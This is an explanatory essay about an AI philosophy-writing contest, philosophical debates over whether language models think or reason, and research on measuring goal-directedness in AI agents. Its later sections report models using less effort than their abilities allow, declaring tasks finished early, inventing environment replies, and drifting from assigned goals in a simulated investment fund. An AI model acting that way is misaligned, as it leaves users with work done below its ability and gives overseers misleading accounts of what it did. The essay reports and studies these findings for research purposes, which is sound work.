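Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore are running the AI Philosophy Competition to measure what AI can do in philosophy "in a way transparent to the philosophical community", according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. Each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. The essays had to be "primarily AI-generated", but the rules allowed some human guidance, which entrants had to describe in a methodology report.

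The judges are professional philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Herman Cappelen. They will award prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods. Forethought Research is paying for the competition. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

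The judges' opinion of the winning essay will be more informative than its rank, because one essay has to come first even if all of them are bad. If several judges said they would recommend it to a good journal, that would be strong evidence that a person and a model together can produce professional philosophy with the model doing most of the writing. But the judges know that the essays are mostly machine-written, and this could make them harsher or more easily impressed.

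How much credit the model deserves will depend on how much guidance the entrant gives it. One entrant might give a model a single sentence of instructions and submit the first essay it writes. Another might supply the thesis, point out the objections that need answering and throw away 40 drafts. Both essays could count as primarily AI-generated, but the second would owe much more to the entrant. Even an entrant who never suggests an idea contributes a lot by choosing the best three of 100 essays written by a model. In *TASTE*, models did badly at choosing between proposals.

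The methodology reports should help to separate these cases if they are complete. A stronger test would be to have someone else run the winning method on a new question without the entrant's help. If the new essay were as good, the entrant's choices would deserve much less of the credit.

A poor result would be easier to interpret. If experienced philosophers can't get a good essay out of current models even with guidance and selection, the models are unlikely to write one unaided. But this holds only if skilled people made a serious attempt, and a first prize of $3,000 may not have persuaded many of them to spend weeks on it.

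The winning essay's subject will matter too. In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition*, the philosopher Brian Leiter calls the judges good but notes that they lean towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. An essay in formal epistemology, which uses logic and probability to study belief, may contain checkable proofs. Winning with such an essay wouldn't show that a model could write equally well about what makes a life meaningful.

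One commenter on the organisers' announcement wondered whether the winning methods would only work around faults that AI companies will soon fix, or would still make models better at philosophy in five years. The commenter hoped for lasting improvements but predicted workarounds.

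## Objections to philosophy written by language models

Even if the judges of the AI Philosophy Competition admire the winning essay, some philosophers will object to it. Some deny that models can do philosophy, on the grounds that models don't think or aren't creative. Others say that a good text isn't good evidence of that ability, because a model can imitate reasoning and readers can't easily tell how much thought went into the text. Others object that machine-written philosophy isn't worth having, however good it is. This could be true even if models can do philosophy.

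### Whether models think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, give a short argument:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows, because a thinking ChatGPT would have to be both rational and not rational. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager 2026) sets out the reasons behind the premises. A rational thinker, in this sense, makes mostly correct inferences, and an inference is correct if the starting beliefs entail or support the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang defend the first premise by imagining a being whose evidence never supports anything it believes. They think we should conclude that it isn't a thinker, rather than that it is an extremely bad one.

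They defend the second premise by arguing that all of ChatGPT's evidence would be about words. If it concluded that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon because "Armstrong" usually follows "the first person on the Moon was", it would be confusing a fact about a phrase with a fact about the world.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise because a bad inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who marks a student's step wrong still accepts that the student made an inference. If making inferences is a kind of thinking, then an irrational system that makes them is thinking.

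This isn't quite enough, because the student gets most steps right. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that a system that is wrong nearly all the time can't be inferring. But on one theory that Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, a mind infers by following formal rules built into it, and those rules may be bad. Their example is a rule for inferring "A" from "if A then B" and "B". The example isn't ideal, since B can be evidence for A, but on this theory a mind with a worse rule would still be inferring.

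The second premise now looks even weaker. When Claude writes a proof that Lean accepts, every step follows from what came before. If we suppose, for the sake of argument, that Claude thinks and that the proof expresses its thoughts, then those inferences are correct. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the thoughts are only about symbols, but they would need a better reason than that Claude learned from text. Most people also learned about the Moon landing from other people's words, and their thoughts are still about the Moon landing.

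Gottlieb and colleagues don't conclude that models reason. They suspect that models, if they think at all, think only by association. Someone who was sick after eating poisoned fish may feel ill whenever they smell fish, even though they know that the poison was to blame. Conditioning can weaken this link, but reasons can't. The argument about models is similar:

1. If conditioning can directly change a step from one thought to another, and reasons can't, the step is probably associative.
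2. Conditioning can directly change a model's steps, and reasons can't.
3. So a model's steps are probably associative.

Training fits the second premise fairly well. A model that has only seen "sleep" followed by "furiously" will stop predicting "furiously" after enough ordinary text. If human raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops saying it. Conversation is harder to reconcile with the premise. A user who points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas seems to give the model a reason to stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that nobody can act on a reason without believing it. A model's beliefs would be in its weights, and the weights don't change during a conversation.

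That answer is unconvincing, because their own definition of thoughts includes momentary judgements as well as lasting beliefs. If a person with severe amnesia changed their mind during a conversation and remembered none of it the next day, we would still say that they had responded to a reason.

Even if models only associate, we couldn't judge from that how good their philosophy can be. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a system can have an ability that involves inference without making the inference itself. Our visual system works out how far away things are, but we don't infer the distance. Similarly, a mind that only associates might produce a sound objection to utilitarianism. Critics could refuse to call this philosophy, but they would have no reason to expect the objection to be bad.

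### The appearance of explanation

Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it rained. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the name abduction to this kind of inference, from an effect to a possible cause. A stronger form, inference to the best explanation, compares several possible causes and accepts the one that best accounts for the evidence. Philosophers often use it, for instance when they argue that objective moral facts best explain why people agree about cruelty.

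Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to reason this way. They imagine telling a model that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside some spilt coffee. The model suggests that Bob slipped on the coffee, or fainted and dropped the cup, and then picks slipping as more plausible. It seems to have compared two explanations. Their argument that it has not goes roughly like this:

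1. Reasoning to the best explanation means testing hypotheses for truth against the evidence.
2. A language model only produces likely continuations of a text, and nothing in that process tests for truth.
3. So a model does not reason to the best explanation. It looks as if it does because it learned from texts by people who did.

Floridi and colleagues support the second premise with several empirical claims about how models behave. Evidence from later models is relevant to these claims.

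| Claim in December 2025 | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|
| Models struggle with problems unlike those in their training | False in mathematics, where models have helped to prove results that nobody had proved before |
| They are unreliable at complex mathematics | Out of date |
| They guess when they don't know | Still often true of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| They don't check their answers without outside help | Too strong, since Claude Opus 5 found its own mistake in reading a chemical spectrum |
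| They often accept bad arguments unless told to criticise them | The cited study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; Claude Opus 4.5 still accepted far more counterexamples than people did |

Floridi and colleagues could reply that the mathematical results depended on Lean. They say that a model that needs another system to check its work "only proves the point". But people need outside help too, and Floridi and colleagues' own list of safeguards on human reasoning includes experiments, debates and even language models. If relying on Lean meant that Claude wasn't reasoning, then a chemist who relied on a laboratory wouldn't be reasoning either.

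Other parts of their case can't be tested this way. When models outperform people, Floridi and colleagues suggest that the models have learned patterns from many examples. When newer models give better explanations, they say that the models have become better at approximating human language. If every success counts as better imitation, no performance could count against the theory. The dispute is then about what should be called reasoning. It would be the redescription fallacy to conclude that models can't reason from the fact that they produce likely tokens.

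Part of their account does fit the evidence on philosophy. They compare models to brainstorming assistants that produce ideas without filtering them for quality, and the Counterexample Game and *TASTE* also suggest that models are better at coming up with ideas than at choosing between them when there is no quick way to check. The difference is one of degree, and it has been shrinking on at least one measure, since models' ratings of philosophical arguments have moved steadily closer to experts'.

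### Prompts and creativity

Descartes thought that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to suit whatever people said to it. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, a paper under review, revives this idea in a form that owes much to the linguist Noam Chomsky. It distinguishes creativity from productivity, the ability to combine elements into new structures according to rules or some other system. The argument is:

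1. Creative language is often new, suits the situation and does not depend on any identifiable stimulus.
2. Everything a language model writes depends on an identifiable stimulus, its input.
3. So a model's writing is productive but not creative.

The first premise draws on Chomsky's 1959 criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as responses to stimuli. Someone looking at a painting might say that it is Dutch, that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that it reminds them of a holiday. Chomsky thought that talk of stimuli explained nothing, because we can identify the stimulus for each remark only after hearing it.

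A chatbot's stimulus is easy to identify because somebody typed it. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* applies this point even to an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the disproof would be merely productive even if the model understood that it was correct. No essay could pass this test, however original, so failing it doesn't show how good a model's essays can be.

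Agents make the second premise harder to defend, because they can work for hours on one instruction. The paper answers that everything an agent does still serves the original request, and it gives the same answer about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents wrote more than 120,000 posts there within days, and some discussed a religion called Crustafarianism. But people had registered the agents and directed them to post on particular subjects, and the software periodically prompted the agents to take part.

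The agents that found the ART array are a better test. Their brief explains why they were reading about reverse transcriptases, but not why one of them stopped at a row of repeats. The stimulus was presumably the DNA that the agent had just read, but an observer could identify that stretch as the stimulus only after the agent remarked on it. Chomsky made the same complaint about Skinner. A model reliably produces some output when given an input, but a philosopher also reliably gives some answer to a question in a seminar, and that doesn't tell us what the answer will be.

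A defender could point out that a computer with the same weights, inputs and random numbers could reproduce everything the agent wrote, so the agent's behaviour has a complete physical cause. If that rules out creativity, then people can be creative only if their brains don't work this way. The paper argues that nobody has found causes that fully explain what people say, and leaves open whether anyone will. Assuming that brains don't work this way goes much further than observing that chatbots wait for prompts.

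A person, or a schedule that a person wrote, has to start even a long-running agent, so people still choose most of the questions. The results can be creative anyway, since a student can write a creative essay on a title that a tutor chose. But who chooses the questions matters more in philosophy than in most subjects, because finding a new puzzle can be a larger contribution than answering an old one.

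### Authorship as evidence

In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, who had helped to build the imitation of Dennett, explained why he wants journals to reject AI-written papers. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes him at length. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Readers have too little time and expertise to judge every text purely on its merits, so they need other evidence of which texts deserve attention.
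2. Knowing that a human expert wrote a text is better evidence of this than knowing that a model did.
3. Providing such evidence is a large and growing part of what journals do.
4. So journals should reject papers written by models.

Schwitzgebel accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but he thinks authorship matters to how far readers should trust a text before checking it. An expert's choice of words reflects distinctions that even the expert may not be aware of making. A philosopher who approves a model's draft may accept, without scrutiny, an imprecise word that she would never have written herself. He does not object to every use of models in philosophical writing.

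In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue for the opposite policy. The main purpose of journals, they say, is to spread excellent philosophy, so if a model writes an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. They imagine that Bob wakes up to find he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal, and the editors accept it before reading his cover letter explaining what happened. Most people would say the journal should still publish it, which suggests that how a paper came about doesn't matter.

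These views conflict less than they seem to. Eva and colleagues assume that the paper is excellent, while Schwitzgebel asks how anyone would know that it is. If Bob wrote 500 papers a night and nearly all of them were bad, the editors would have good reason to stop reading them, even though they might miss a brilliant one.

*Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have already flooded some journals. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher and journal editor Kenny Easwaran wrote that he had suspected about a dozen submissions of being largely AI-written, and that only one had seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He believes, though, that a worthwhile AI-written paper is possible.

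Several of Schwitzgebel's readers replied that this evidence matters only before publication, because acceptance by a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that the author's identity adds little. Another reader answered that published papers vary greatly in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees.

Which side is right depends on how reliable the referees are. Suppose that 40 out of 100 papers by experts are good, compared with 10 out of 100 by models, and that referees accept 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. They will accept 32 good papers and 6 bad ones by experts, so 84% of the experts' published papers will be good. They will accept 8 good papers and 9 bad ones by models, so only 47% of those will be good. If the referees accepted 1% of bad papers, the figures would be 98% and 90%, and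 readers could mostly ignore whether an expert or a model wrote a paper.

Referees in philosophy are probably not that reliable. The Prindle Institute (2026) describes a published ethics article that, according to a critic, cites works that don't exist and others that don't support its claims. The critic saw these citations as clear signs of AI involvement. If the critic is right, the journal's reviewers missed problems that anyone could have found by looking up the references.

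Eva and colleagues propose that at least one person should have to sponsor each AI-written paper, checking the citations and vouching for its quality. A journal might also let each philosopher sponsor only one paper a year. This limit would reduce the number of AI-written submissions and give sponsors a reason to choose carefully, but a sponsor can accept a draft uncritically as easily as an author can.

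Schwitzgebel's second premise depends on his claim that human experts think "differently and better" than language models. This claim is the only part of his argument about what models can do, and it may not stay true. In chess, a computer's choice of a move is now better evidence that the move is good than a grandmaster's choice is. If models became better than philosophers at judging arguments, then by the same reasoning readers would have more grounds to trust a paper by a model.

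### Whether philosophy aims at truths

Defenders of AI in philosophy often say that nobody would care who discovered a cure for cancer as long as it worked. Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, thinks that this comparison misunderstands the subject. His argument can be put like this:

1. The comparison works only if the point of philosophy is to pile up truths.
2. Philosophers have disagreed about every major question for millennia, and theories return after others have supposedly refuted them, so philosophy will never produce such a pile.
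3. Its value lies partly in expressing a particular person's outlook and in discussion with other people.
4. So it matters where philosophical ideas come from, and handing the work to a model loses much of its value.

One commenter replied that philosophy is better at finding truths than it looks. People once considered it a philosophical question whether matter is made of atoms, or whether the universe had a beginning. These questions became part of science when people found ways to make progress on them, so the questions still called philosophical are the ones nobody has settled.

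Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophers accumulate results about arguments, even if they never agree on which theory is true. Behaviourists, for example, held that being in pain means being disposed to behave in certain ways, such as wincing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Philosophers who disagree about what pain is can still agree that this is a serious problem for behaviourism. If finding such problems is part of the point of philosophy, a model that found a new one would have contributed something. Jimenez-Cordero expects models to excel at this because the work involves trying many combinations of theories and objections, though they would first have to get better at recognising which objections work.

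Kaufman also doubts that models can help anyone understand beauty or virtue, which involve human feelings that models lack. This part of his objection does concern ability, but it seems too sweeping, because a philosopher who has never seen colours can still find a contradiction in a theory of colour. Still, it has some force where an argument rests on people's reactions to a case. For example, someone who asks whether a person born without legs is unfree to walk wants the reader's own reaction, and a model may have only other people's reactions to rely on.

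A third commenter argued that even if Kaufman is wrong and philosophy does accumulate truths, working something out for yourself or with other people could be valuable in its own right. That value might outweigh the time a model would save.

Daniel Greco, a philosopher who has handled suspected AI-written papers as an editor and referee, discussed a similar worry in the comments on refereeing at Daily Nous, using the analogy of a doctor searching for a cure for cancer. The doctor might find the search deeply meaningful, but it would be perverse to hope that nobody else finds a cure first. Greco argued that if philosophy papers benefit people other than their authors, philosophers should not want to prevent a machine from writing better ones. Daniel Groll replied that a cure works on patients who know nothing about it, whereas a philosophy paper is useless to people who can't appreciate it,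 and they learn to appreciate philosophy largely by doing it. If models did most of the philosophy, people might lose the ability to benefit from the results.

Greco answered that most people who study logic know they will never match Kurt Gödel, but they still work through his proofs to understand them. People could study a model's philosophy in the same way. This seems right, and if so, Groll's objection is a reason for people to keep doing philosophy rather than to reject a good paper by a model. But Greco's answer would not satisfy those who think that the inquiry matters as well as the result. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues that people disagree about what ethical inquiry demands of the inquirer, so nobody can judge it by its output alone. Loi proposes that authors be open about how they used AI.

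Whether people would keep doing philosophy is partly an empirical question. Eva and colleagues point to chess, which has become more popular since computers overtook the best human players. But chess players mainly want to beat one another, which they can still do. A philosopher who hopes to be the first to solve a problem has more to lose, because a language model could solve it first.

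## What goal-directedness means and how it is measured

Completing a task, being able to complete it and trying to complete it are different things, and each can occur without the others. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she walks out halfway through. Another may work until the last minute and fail because he never understood the subject. A third may pass by ticking boxes at random.

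A failure that comes from a tendency can look like a lack of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that prefers red to blue and has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, although the model can compare the numbers. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference would cause that mistake. The researchers pushed models' tendencies in both directions and found that measurements of ability and tendency together predicted the models' performance better than either did alone.

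Researchers have defined goal-directedness in several ways, and not all of the definitions separate it from ability.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure.

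Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who ignores the cheese can only give each direction a probability of 50%. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes can give a move towards it a probability of 80%. The mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese is the difference between the average logarithms of the probabilities that the two people gave to its moves. The goal-based prediction averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the 50% guess averages ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

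A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. The score is lower when success is easier. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world by enlarging the goal area. An optimal agent's score fell, because doing well became weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at anything.

The measure has two drawbacks for language models. It mixes goal-directedness with ability, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell scores lower than one with a good nose, even if both want the cheese equally. It also depends on which outcomes the researcher looks at. Anything that always acts the same way in the same circumstances perfectly pursues the goal of acting exactly that way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful. A researcher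 would have to score the model against some effect of the text, such as whether a program runs.

### Acting well for a sparse reward

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from the idea that some goals require more foresight than others. A chess player who earns points for every capture can do fairly well by looking one move ahead, but a player who earns points only for checkmate has to plan. A reward that is zero or close to it in nearly all situations, like the one for checkmate, is called sparse.

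A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Xu and Rivera imagine picking a reward at random, either a sparse one or one spread over all situations, and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability of getting it from a sparse reward divided by the probability of getting it from a spread-out one. Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate which kind of reward a policy came from. If both kinds are equally common and the classifier gives an 80% probability that the reward was sparse, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

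They tried a version of this on Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They trained copies of the model on mathematics problems, some using the prediction error on one random token in each text and others using the error on every token. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The classifier ranked models trained on a different set of problems in the expected order, with one-token training highest, ten-token training in the middle and full training lowest.

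So the two kinds of training leave recognisable traces. But these traces fall well short of showing that the models have goals, because it isn't obvious that learning from one token in each text makes a model far-sighted. The comparison with a chess player who earns points only for checkmate is loose, and the experiment didn't test whether the one-token models planned further ahead.

### Using the abilities one has

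Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with the problem of ability directly. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is:

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)]) / (max E[R(π′)] − E[R(π₀)])

- π is the model's policy.
- R is the return, meaning the total score on the task, and E[R(π)] is the average score that the model gets.
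- π₀ is a policy that chooses actions at random, so E[R(π₀)] is the average score from random behaviour.
- c is the model's level of the capabilities that the task needs.
- π′ stands for any policy open to a system with those capabilities, so max E[R(π′)] is the best average score the model could get by using them fully.

Scores range from 0 for a model that does no better than chance to 1 for a model that does as well as it can. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated what the model could do.

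For example, suppose three models have to answer 100 questions, each about a different document. Each question has four options, so guessing gives an average of 25 correct answers. The researchers first give each model single questions to measure how well it does when it reads the document. They then give it all 100 questions as one task.

| Model | Average score | Score if it used its abilities fully | Goal-directedness |
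|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 55 | (55 − 25)/(55 − 25) = 1 |
| B | 55 | 85 | (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.5 |
| C | 70 | 85 | (70 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.75 |

Models A and B both score 55, but for different reasons. A reads every document but often misunderstands what it reads. B reads 50 documents, gets 85% of the questions about them right and guesses on the rest, which gives 42.5 + 12.5 = 55. Model C reads 75 documents and scores higher than A, but it is less goal-directed because it could have done better.

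### Stacking blocks

To apply the formula, researchers need to know how well a model would do if it used its abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues estimated this by breaking tasks into parts and testing the model on each one. Each task involved three to five virtual blocks, 5 to 10 centimetres tall, which the model handled by typing commands.

In one task, the model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging 16 readings of a 10-centimetre block would reduce the typical error from about 1 centimetre to a quarter of a centimetre. In a separate test, the model only had to work out the height of one block. The researchers added the errors from this test to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, then calculated which two blocks a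 model with those errors would choose. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how tall a tower the model should have built on average.

Another task was to divide the blocks between two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. The model was given the heights of the blocks, and the separate tests covered listing the possible arrangements, working out the tower heights and choosing the best arrangement. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the software replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task included all of this and also required the model to measure the blocks.

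They ran these tests on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies. Most of the eight fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall could have been due to chance.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of the readings were above 10 centimetres, which is taller than any block could be. Gemini wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took none and built a poor pair of towers.

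An alternative explanation is that models get worse as the conversation gets longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate parts in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task themselves, so length explains only part of the drop. The models ranked similarly across tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. The tower test resembles one in which psychologists give people anagrams, some of them unsolvable, and see how long they persist.

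Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it did much worse than its separate test predicted.

The formula measures how much of an ability goes unused but not why, so it doesn't show that the models are lazy or don't care about the blocks. Companies may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. The models may also underestimate how much a bad measurement will harm their later results. The method assumes that models make a full effort in the separate tests. A model that didn't would look less capable than it is, and so more goal-directed.

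### Measurements on newer models

More recent studies have not repeated the block test, but several examine whether newer models use what is available to them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on using the model, could see how much money was left, and was encouraged to spend it. One spent just over a third of the money and the other about 40%. Both submitted papers that their own automated reviewers had rejected, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected them too. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

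The agents' score on Everitt's definition looks low, but it can't be calculated because the denominator depends on how good the papers would have been if the agents had spent their full budget, which nobody knows. Kirgis and colleagues also think that the agents had little grasp of what their limits on time and money meant. If so, the agents may have stopped exploring because they misjudged how much they had left, even if they were strongly directed at the goal.

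*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports similar behaviour in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which often declared a task complete early in the run. By contrast, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested five leading agents and found that they kept working on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Stopping early would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. Persistence alone is therefore a poor measure of goal-directedness, which is also a reason to put less weight on the falling tower than on the main block tasks.

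Other researchers have tested whether agents stick to a goal over a long task. *Technical Report* (2025), an early evaluation, found that all the agents it tested drifted from their goals to some degree. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, then sent them messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, the models hardly drifted over 30 steps. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal, several carried on in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted doing so across versions of the experiment.

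In one version, the instructions required a switch from reducing emissions to making a profit, and the newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had missed the switch. Most identified the current goal and put new money into profitable shares. But they kept the environmental shares the fund already owned, although the instructions required them to use the whole budget. The same models had sold such shares in other versions, so they were able to do so here. This is good evidence that a model can identify its goal, have the ability to pursue it and still not pursue it fully.

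Consistency matters to Dennett's definition as well, because a goal doesn't help predict behaviour that varies at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into a consistent part (bias) and a random part (variance). Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance.

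Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. They wanted to find out whether the models' errors came from steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were random, which makes that explanation less likely. The result is weaker evidence against pursuit of the right goal, because a model could pursue that goal unreliably, just as a darts player with an unsteady hand can aim at the bullseye and miss in all directions.

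### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a researcher's formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own.

Some of their cases involve goals that behaviour can't affect. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other way of trying to get it. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is optimal for reaching the black hole. These cases are only a minor problem for the measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, which gives a score of 0 when actions make no difference to the outcome. They treat the score as evidence, so a score of 0 in a maze without cheese means only that the mouse's behaviour there provides no evidence about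 whether it wants cheese.

A harder problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. All of these goals predict the same run. Researchers can tell some of them apart by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, but other descriptions will always fit everything the mouse has done.

Everitt's definition avoids part of this problem because somebody gave the model its goal, but the wording of the goal can still be ambiguous. In the two-tower task, the model was told to build towers of "roughly equal height" and also to make the shorter one as tall as possible. A model that measured each block once might have been competently pursuing the looser aim of roughly equal height. The task of building the tallest tower is less ambiguous, and most models fell short there too.

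Goal-directedness is also harder to calculate when there is more than one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. To work out which, the other mouse has to consider what its rival expects it to do, which depends on what it expects the rival to do, and so on. The calculations quickly become unmanageable. This seriously limits the formal methods, since agents often work with people and other agents, but it doesn't mean there is no goal-directedness to measure.

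Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system, because two systems could pursue the same goal with completely different internal workings. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as with an astronaut who is heading for Venus but thinks of it only as the Evening Star. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, though Rajcic and Søgaard concede that they may have used the wrong kind of classifier. The test also used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations, which show what a network does with a particular input.

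Their argument is convincing against anyone who hopes to identify a system's one true goal from its behaviour. But a measurement can depend on an observer's choice and still be objective. A car's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the road or to the car beside it, but everyone who makes the same comparison should get the same answer. Similarly, once researchers have fixed a goal, a way of scoring it and a set of situations, how well a model does is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this use of the measures, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions hold.

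### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that an agent fails because it is mistaken about its surroundings. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, some open and some full of walls. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. A standard search program could calculate the best moves from any position.

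The model chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

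They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The resulting map was poor on walls but usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, within two squares on average. For example, if the map put the goal above the agent when it was to the right, a move upwards would be a mistake on the real grid but correct on the map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were correct on its map. The share was 88% in fairly open grids and 37% in the most maze-like ones.

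This suggests that many of the failures came from a mistaken picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal, but the evidence is not conclusive. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would match a wrong map by chance. The map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did, at 82.5% compared with about 87%. The researchers think this is because they had to pick a single position for the agent and the goal when the model's picture was vague. When they allowed several positions, the maps explained more of the moves, but this also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

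Another probe was used to look for plans. It correctly predicted the next step 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about its move and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Its predictions of later steps were much less accurate, though still better than guessing.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. Changing a single layer at the places where the probe had found the map had no effect. The evidence that the map guides the model's moves is therefore still weak.

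This work answers Rajcic and Søgaard on one point, their argument that methods which look inside a system may find nothing. The activations contained information about the goal's position and the model's next few moves, which helped to explain its mistakes. The work also gives researchers a way to tell whether an agent took a wrong turn because of a false belief or a lack of effort, which they can't tell from behaviour alone.

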